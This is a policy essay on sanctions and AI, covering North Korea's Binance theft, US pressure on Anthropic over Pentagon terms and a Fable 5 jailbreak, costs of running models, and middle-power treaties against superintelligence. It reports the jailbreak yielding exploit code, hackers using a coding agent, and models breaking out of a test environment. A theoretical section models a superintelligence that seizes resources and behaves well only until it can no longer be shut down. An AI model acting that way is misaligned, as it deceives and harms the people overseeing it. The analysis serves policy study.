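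Ori Segal, who runs a cybersecurity company, disagrees. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the only new element was the hackers' use of the victim's own AI tool. The fake recruiter, malicious file and reused passwords were all familiar, and "none of it required a model".

Segal has the better evidence so far. The one documented use of AI involved Binance's own system, and it is unclear how much that system helped. Fake job interviews were already a well-known trick. The FBI has also linked TraderTraitor to the theft of about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The latest theft may have been four times larger mainly because Binance had more to steal. But the hackers could have used AI privately, to write code or prepare the interview, without leaving a trace.

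The laundering was heavily automated as well. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves moved the money through about 12,000 wallets in about 40,000 transactions, switching to a new wallet every 25 seconds. The co-founder of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thought people were supervising ordinary automation rather than leaving the work to an AI agent. Ordinary scripts can apparently already outpace many of the checks that sanctions enforcement relies on.

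North Korea probably received much less than $6.3 billion. Binance and other companies froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent, which shows that even cryptocurrency has hubs where someone can stop a payment. A researcher quoted by Greig says that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze, so they presumably pay less.

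Even so, an analyst at TRM Labs, another tracing company, told Bloomberg that North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years. Income on that scale weakens sanctions meant to deprive a government of money. It does less to weaken measures that deny a government restricted goods, because the government still has to find someone willing to sell them.

AI servers cost about $400,000 each on the suspected smuggling routes into China. If North Korea kept $3 billion and spent it all on servers at that price, it could buy 7,500 of them, with some 60,000 chips, enough to train a fairly advanced model. But it would have to get the servers past export controls, find around 90 megawatts of electricity to run them, and keep a large data centre supplied with spare parts.

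## Pressure on companies, small groups and AI systems

A government has far more power over an AI company in its own country than over a rival state, because the company and its suppliers have to obey that government's laws. In 2026 the US government pressured the American developer Anthropic twice. Anthropic refused the first demand and largely met the second.

### What an AI company depends on

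Anthropic rents its chips mainly from Amazon and Google. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers and is a major investor in the company. A government that could influence Amazon would therefore have leverage over Anthropic through its computing power, sales and funding.

Renting on this scale requires long-term spending commitments. In November 2026, Fortune reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly to afford them.

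Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. If Anthropic had lost a tenth of its revenue without being able to cut costs, its operating loss would have quadrupled to almost $2.3 billion. Investors can cover such losses, and they gave Anthropic $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. But *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the leading developers as commercially fragile because they depend on investors' confidence. Sanctions that frightened investors could do more damage than the lost sales.

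Legal permission matters more than chips, money or customers, because a company with plenty of all three still can't sell a model abroad if its government requires a licence and refuses to grant one.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

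*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out both sides' reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that the armed forces can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

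On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth's ban worked like secondary sanctions, with American contractors as the third parties.

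The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. In a memo supporting the decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had sought a role in approving operations, questioned one use of its technology and become hostile in the press. Anthropic replied that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

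Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began removing Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Contractors' trade associations described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some members would have to rebuild products that contained Claude or had been made with its help.

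### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the majority's reasoning.

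| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Danger from Claude | No greater than from any other "black box" model | Claude's built-in restrictions had already blocked tasks that government users requested |
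| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalty | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws, but the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied heavily on timing. The Pentagon had not called Anthropic's restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place, and it punished the company the day after Amodei's public refusal. The Washington majority gave more weight to the government's right to judge military risks. The evidence on blocked tasks is harder to assess. The incident described in the California ruling involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, but the Washington judges referred to more than one case.

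In April, the Washington court had also refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war, the news site MeriTalk reported. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

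Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion from defence work stands, and there is no sign that it has made Anthropic give up either restriction.

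### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

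Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) notes that this was odd for a major investor in Anthropic. However, an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its views on the model.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

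The White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

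Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It added that if a jailbreak this narrow justified a recall, the leading developers could hardly release any new models. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the code for exploiting the vulnerability. That is good evidence that this jailbreak added little danger, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. Officials may still have worried that a model this capable would have other, more serious jailbreaks.

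The legal basis was weak as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreigner who sends a question to a model receives an answer but not the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the directive a week later.

The shutdown did much of its damage outside Anthropic. Businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Politicians in Europe called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. CEPA points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Even a developer that cooperates with testing can therefore lose its product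 overnight.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of attempts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to:

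- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models
- report serious jailbreaks quickly
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government

Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for almost two years, so the concession was smaller than it looks from the list. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

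### Why Anthropic resisted once and gave way once

The concession inequality helps explain the difference. Anthropic had little reason to protect a jailbreak, so V, the value of what it had to give up, was low in June. The cost of resisting was very high, because the company couldn't sell its newest models to anyone. It could also expect relief once it fixed the problem, and relief came after 18 days.

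In the Pentagon dispute, V was much higher. Anthropic said that removing the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The cost was also lower than it first appeared, because Lin suspended the widest measures after a month and Anthropic still had its commercial customers. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier.

Conceding might not have ended the pressure either. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded from this that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. But Anthropic couldn't have known this in February, when Hegseth's ultimatum implied that agreeing would be enough.

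Pressure on one company can also change what others do. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government needs milder remedies for security problems and a standard way to evaluate them. Without a standard, developers may become less willing to tell officials about flaws.

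### When the government needs the company

Hegseth's two threats in February were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The government still needed Claude. Hegseth wanted up to six more months of service while the Pentagon switched suppliers, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

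Anthropic's position improved further in April, when it announced an earlier version of Mythos that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. On 17 April, Amodei discussed working together on the model with senior White House officials, seven weeks after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Around the same time, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model.

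As with magnets, a company's leverage depends largely on how quickly the government could replace its product. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers that could replace Claude, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Mythos was harder to replace. But leverage based on a technical lead lasts only until a competitor releases something as good, which can happen quickly.

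A government can also give a domestic company orders that it can't give a foreign supplier. The United States might be able to order an American developer to hand over a model, while it has no power to order a Chinese refinery to produce magnets. But it would get a fixed copy of the model. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. A seized model would therefore gradually fall behind unless the company's researchers were willing to keep working on it for the government, and many of them could resign.

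Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments could protect it too. If the government ruined the company, its cloud providers, chipmakers and lenders would share the losses. The government might hesitate for that reason alone, as it would with a very large bank.

### Small groups and the cost of running a model

A small group has no such protection, but it also needs far less compute if it runs a finished model instead of training one.

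Suppose a group wanted to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration's abandoned framework would have controlled a closed model's parameters. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. The training would take

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

on one chip, or about 7,900 years. To finish in three months, the group would need about 32,000 chips.

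Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token answer. The compute used for the training run would be enough for almost two trillion such answers. Memory is often a tighter limit than compute. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each. That fits in the memory of two servers with eight H200 chips each.

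| Task | Hardware | Cost at an assumed $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips for three months | About $210 million |
| Run Kimi K3 | 16 chips | About $35,000 a month |
| Run Qwen 3.8 27B | A laptop | No rental needed |

The programmer Willison (2026) has run the smallest of these models, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. Chip controls can stop a group from secretly assembling 32,000 chips, but they are unlikely to stop it from getting 16, let alone a laptop.

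Whether this is dangerous depends on what open-weight models can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a July 2026 test of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes, in which the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 also failed all 41 tasks that required taking full control of a widely used piece of browser software, while the best closed models managed about 20. So a group limited to open-weight models is at a real disadvantage, but it could still break into a poorly defended network.

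A group that uses a company's hosted model is easier to stop than one that runs its own copy. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could see the activity because the model ran on its service. If the hackers had downloaded a model and run it themselves, no developer could have monitored them or closed their account.

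### What financial sanctions can still reach

Sanctions can make it harder for a group to rent servers, buy equipment and pay its members. They can also reach the businesses it relies on, such as hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. A ransomware gang has to turn its ransoms into spendable money, which gives investigators a chance to find the gang.

But AI attacks are cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a large organisation cost about £65 in AI use. A group with £1 million could still afford about 770 attempts if sanctions froze 95 per cent of its money. It would struggle much more to run thousands of AI agents for months. Sanctions are therefore better at limiting how much a group can do than at preventing a single attack. They do little against a group that steals its computing power by hijacking cloud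 accounts.

The best time to put pressure on an open-weight developer is before it publishes a model. The US government can pressure an American company at that stage, but it has much less influence over the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

### A model of trade with a superintelligence

An AI system acting for itself would be a more unusual target, and there is no clear real example of such a system. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were pursuing the task they had been given, in a test environment that OpenAI had failed to isolate. The best-developed account of how sanctions might restrain an AI system acting for itself is theoretical.

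Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can buy or steal it. The AI does better by stealing than by trading, unless it is punished. Punishments could include fines, limits on electricity and compute, or loss of internet access.

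A threat works only if humans would be better off carrying it out. Suppose the AI gains 10 from unpunished theft and 6 from trade, and loses 5 if humans punish it. Humans lose 8 if they let the theft go, or 3 if they recover the zinc and impose the punishment. They will punish theft, and the AI, expecting this, will trade. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, they would let the theft go, and the AI would steal.

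Thompson then makes humanity's position progressively weaker.

| Situation | What could restrain the AI | What a patient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish it | Penalties for theft | Trades |
| It is too strong to punish but has rivals | Humans can move production to a rival's territory | Takes only part of the zinc |
| It has no rivals and humans can't escape | Taking everything would reduce future production | Takes a regular share, like a tax |
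| It has only one chance to take the zinc | Humans produce only what they need until it pays | Pays in advance |

In the two middle situations, the AI compares taking everything now with taking less for ever. Let G be what it gets by taking everything once, T what it gets each year by taking a moderate share, and F what it would get each year after taking everything, when humans have fled or are producing less. The discount factor δ is the value to the AI today of receiving one unit next year. Restraint pays if

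δ ≥ (G − T) / (G − F)

If G is 100, T is 30 and F is 10, then δ must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI that values next year's zinc at 90 per cent of this year's will hold back, but one that values it at 60 per cent will take everything.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI cares little about the future. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

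### Where the model could fail

Thompson's argument depends on the AI needing something that humans produce. He argues that even an AI better than people at everything might leave zinc production to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. But people also use land and energy. If a worker's zinc is worth 10 to the AI and the resources that keep the worker alive would be worth 15 in another use, the AI gains 5 by taking those resources, so a threat to withhold zinc would not deter it. Thompson recognises that his main analysis doesn't cover an AI that needed nothing from people. Such an AI would have no reason to steal their goods, but it might harm them while pursuing its own aims.

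A long life doesn't guarantee patience either. If the AI could double whatever it seized within a year by investing it in robots and factories, one unit next year would be worth only half a unit today. With δ at 0.5, the AI in the example would take everything. Fear of being shut down also lowers δ. If the AI sees a 30 per cent chance each year that humans or a rival will destroy it, δ can't be higher than 0.7, which is still too low to hold it back. Threatening to shut down an AI could therefore make it more likely to seize what it can, unless humans can convince it that good behaviour would keep it safe.

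The results also depend on which choices Thompson allows humans and the AI. Humans can refuse to produce a surplus when the AI has only one chance to take it, but not when it taxes them every year. In the one-chance case, the AI cannot threaten to hurt people until they produce more, though human rulers have often done so. Thompson discusses enslavement separately and argues that a patient owner would keep its workers healthy enough to be productive. That may avoid extinction, but few people would say that sanctions had worked.

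Humanity also acts as a single player in the model. In reality, some people would probably sell zinc to the AI while others tried to withhold it, just as companies broke the Cold War embargo when they saw competitors making sales. The AI could also offer some governments protection or technology in return for breaking the boycott.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that the AI's strength is fixed in each situation, but a real system could become stronger over time. Today's hosted models are easy to punish. For example, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. An AI that understood this would have good reason to trade peacefully until it controlled its own chips and power supply. Its good behaviour until then would be very weak evidence of what it would do once humans could no longer cut it off.

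## How other states could pressure the leading AI powers

The United States and China lead in AI, but both depend on suppliers and customers in middle powers. "Middle powers" is a loose term for countries such as Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain, which have advanced industries or large markets but can't match the two leaders in AI. They could use that dependence to try to stop the leaders from building superintelligence, or to bargain for a share of the benefits.

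### What middle powers could withhold

An embargo on chips and chipmaking machines would hit the United States harder than China. American developers depend on Taiwanese, Dutch and Korean suppliers, whereas China has already lost legal access to most of the best chips and tools. Many American officials would probably see the embargo as helping China, whatever its purpose. To put similar pressure on Beijing, middle powers would need other measures, such as refusing to service the older lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers still use, or closing their markets to Chinese AI.

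The embargo would also have gaps, because Micron is American, TSMC has a factory in Arizona, and American data centres would keep the chips they already had.

Governments may also have less control over their country's position than it seems. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but finds only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four positions, while local companies hold one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory gives a government control by itself. The United States can also interfere, because its export rules cover some foreign chipmaking equipment that relies on American technology (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

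### A treaty to stop superintelligence without the superpowers

In 2025 a group of researchers proposed a treaty through which middle powers could prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Their earlier *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The researchers expect many middle powers to make a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects their independence after it wins. Such an alliance wouldn't protect them if the superpower lost control of its AI.

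The treaty would take effect only once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population, so the first countries to sign wouldn't have to confront a superpower alone. The population test is harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada together have more than enough output but only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large countries to join.

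Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. These restrictions would do more damage as membership grew. An AI company that loses a fifth of its foreign market can look for customers in the rest, but few would remain if it lost four-fifths. A country could escape the restrictions by joining and letting inspectors verify its AI work.

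Non-members would face further penalties if they pursued more dangerous research:

- tighter export controls
- sanctions on particular people or organisations
- broad embargoes
- complete economic isolation

The treaty would set out in advance which research would trigger which penalty. Members would act together so that the target would find it harder to single out one of them for retaliation. In extreme cases, they could treat AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The researchers hope this won't be necessary, because either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining a large coalition.

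One objection is that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous losses to get it first. The researchers largely agree, which is why the treaty provides for force. One of them replied that economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers built a military deterrent. But this plan would give the superpowers' leaders a reason to hurry, or to attack the coalition before its deterrent was ready.

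Another objection is that Washington could pressure members one by one. The same researcher accepted this point, which the first version of the proposal hadn't addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties might also discourage countries from joining. The researcher also said that members' leaders would need to be deeply worried about superintelligence, because a government with weaker motives would be easy to tempt away. But the governments that control lithography or memory may not be the most worried ones.

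A middle power might also decide that weapons of mass destruction are cheaper and more reliable than a coalition. This seems most likely if it fears domination by a superpower more than human extinction.

### Why each member would gain by selling

Even countries that all want an embargo may fail to keep one. Suppose ten countries supply a leading AI power. Each country that withholds its supplies loses 3 through missed sales and retaliation, but it makes all ten safer, which is worth 1 to each. If all ten withhold, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. If one sells while the other nine withhold, the seller gains 9. Each country therefore does better by selling, whatever the others do, but if they all sell, they gain nothing.

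The table shows one member's choice while the other nine withhold.

| Situation | It withholds | It sells |
|---|---|---|
| No further measures | 7 | 9 |
| The others pay it 2.5 to withhold | 9.5 | 9 |
| The others impose a penalty of 3 for selling | 7 | 6 |
| Shared reserves halve its losses | 8.5 | 9 |
| The target threatens it with a further loss of 4 | 3 | 9 |

If one member left, the other nine would lose a total of 9, so it can be worth making a side payment of just over 2 to keep it in. But members can't all receive more than they pay in. Instead, each could pay a deposit of 3 into a common fund and lose it if they sold, which would work like the penalty in the table.

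Secondary sanctions would also penalize countries outside the coalition that tried to take over the lost trade. Members would still need to detect illegal sales and agree to punish them, and CoCom did both poorly.

Shared reserves of chips, minerals and other essential goods would reduce the damage from retaliation. In the example, reserves alone aren't enough, but they cut the payment needed from just over 2 to just over 0.5. Brookings recommends a joint stockpile of advanced AI chips, and software that can move easily between cloud providers.

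Pressure on individual members is much harder to offset. After the target's threat, the others would have to pay the threatened member more than 6. If the target threatened four members at once, the remaining six would have to pay more than 24 to keep them, which is more than their continued participation would be worth to the six. Threats that work also require little of the target, because it doesn't have to carry them out.

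The incentives are different if the embargo depends on every member. A supplier that left would then lose the embargo's benefits too, so it would get 0 by selling and 7 by withholding. It would have good reason to stay if it trusted the others. But the target could break the embargo by threatening just one member with a loss of more than 7. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all rely on American military protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. It used a similar threat against South Korea's nuclear plans in the 1970s.

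So far, most countries with strong positions in the chip supply chain have moved closer to Washington. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, began in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August, Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) described a draft American letter telling 35 countries that they couldn't also join a rival Chinese framework. Reuters couldn't establish whether Washington would send it. Brookings points out that the draft didn't name China, and that its ban on "duplicative initiatives" was broad enough to cover an independent group of middle powers.

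The Netherlands shows how mixed a supplier's interests can be. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the country joined Pax Silica in June while lobbying against an American bill to restrict ASML's sales to China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that by late November the Dutch trade minister was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill and was considering countermeasures if it passed (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). European governments are willing to resist Washington together, but in this case they are doing it to keep selling. An embargo against superintelligence would require the Dutch to give up far more trade.

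### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would start with the United States and China as leaders and that other countries would then join.

The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored sites. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computation. People could still use existing models.

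The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Without that ban, even at the slowest rate of progress mentioned earlier, threefold a year, a training run at the legal limit could in three years match one that needs 27 times as much computation today. Rendall and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect that better algorithms will, in the long run, make it possible to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, even if governments accept close monitoring.

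Under the draft agreement, sanctions come after a complaint and before the use of force. A country accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Before taking protective actions, governments should try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies.

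These sanctions would be much easier to use against other countries than against either leader. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. Any member could still take protective action without prior approval, but the Council would review it afterwards. The two leaders would therefore restrain each other mainly through the threat of sabotage or force.

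Scher and colleagues estimate that an American–Chinese halt without wider enforcement might last only a couple of years before another country caught up. MIRI therefore proposes putting strong economic pressure on countries that refuse to join, by cutting off their access to chips and chipmaking equipment and banning imports of their AI services. Members would gain access to shared computing centres, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. If the leading AI powers and their allies took part, non-members would struggle to build advanced chips of their own.

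The difficulty is getting both superpowers to agree, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests smaller steps, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs before negotiating limits. Middle powers could usefully press for these early steps, which would require the leaders to give up much less than a halt would.

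### Chips in return for verified safety rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips to reward countries for regulating AI properly. An international agency would check how each country regulated its most advanced AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import the best chips. Both ideas borrow from nuclear agreements, which combine inspections with access to civilian technology.

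Belfield would start by giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording its owner in a registry. Governments would then track sales and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Belfield expects the concentrated supply chain to make this easier than controlling nuclear equipment. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many stages of AI production have only one to three.

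This would give China a way to earn chips by changing its behaviour, which the present controls do not. But the offer is probably less attractive than it was in 2024, because Beijing now wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. The arrangement would also be hard to apply to the United States, which designs most of the chips and might refuse to let an outside agency judge its developers. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to insist on the same conditions for American buyers.

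A country could also import chips and then abandon the rules. Regular deliveries would discourage this, because a country that broke the rules would lose the next shipment and fall behind as newer chips came out. Belfield accepts that the scheme would be less useful if algorithms improved sharply or developers could spread training across many small sites.

### Trading supplies for guaranteed access

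Other researchers want middle powers to help the United States stay ahead in return for a share of its AI. In May 2026, Leicht's *Cut Off* warned that access to the best models would soon be scarce and selective. The American cutoff of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June made such a deal seem more urgent.

A plan from Forethought relies on America's need for allies against China. Middle powers would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support, and in return would demand the same commercial terms for their companies as American ones get and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres or invest in AI companies in return for guaranteed service. Hosting data centres abroad would also give AI developers more bargaining power with their own government.

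Under the plan, middle powers would use coercion if Washington withheld its models, threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what most politicians would now consider, but argues that there is no credible alternative. Later, allies might demand a way to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Either threat could easily provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

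Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more emphasis on being useful to the leading AI powers. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he advises countries to find industries that will limit what AI can achieve in the physical world, such as robotics, chip equipment and advanced manufacturing. Suppose AI triples what a country's industry can produce. An American industrial base of 100 would then produce 300, and allies with a base of 50 would add 150. To reach 450 without them, the United States would need AI that multiplied its output by 4.5. Leicht wants allies to negotiate early, because he expects their terms to worsen as AI becomes more important.

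In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues argue that holding a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost any future. It is most valuable if AI improves quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. If free models were nearly as good, countries would have less need to bargain for access.

Suppliers could also bargain as a group. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, describes Judith Dada's proposal to combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. The group would be stronger than any member alone, but Washington could again offer each member a separate deal. A country that accepted would get access immediately, so defection might be even more tempting than in an embargo against superintelligence.

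If bargaining failed, middle powers could try to build their own leading model. In a June 2026 interview with podcast host Reed, Leicht estimated the cost at $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project might need 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, along with American coding tools, and the US government could withhold both. It could also retaliate by imposing tariffs or reducing intelligence cooperation. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

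It is difficult for a country to bargain for access to advanced AI while also trying to prevent superintelligence, because selling more chips to the United States in return for better AI speeds up the development that the treaty is meant to stop.

### What a leading power might accept

A target may refuse to give up a lead in AI whatever relief the sender promises, but a narrow or reciprocal demand is more likely to succeed. A coalition's success also depends on whether its members stay together. Suppose they can impose a cost, C, of 20, but the probability that they stay together, s, is only 0.6.

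The United States might lose 8 in V and R by allowing inspectors to check the largest training runs. If it were 90 per cent confident of relief, the left side of the concession inequality would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 20 = 10.8, which is more than 8, so the United States would accept. At 60 per cent confidence, the left side would be only 7.2, so the United States would refuse. If China accepted the same inspections, the loss to the United States might fall to 5, and it would then accept even at 50 per cent confidence.

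A coalition may find it harder than a single government to promise relief, because every member has to lift its own restrictions. It could partly solve this by having the restrictions end automatically once inspectors confirm compliance. Scher and colleagues include a similar rule for protective actions. A government that takes one must state the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop when they are met.

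Inspectors can verify a limit on chips or computation much more easily than a promise never to build superintelligence. But the limit would need revising as training became more efficient, and a government might suspect that each revision was a new demand. An agreed schedule for reviews would help reduce that suspicion.

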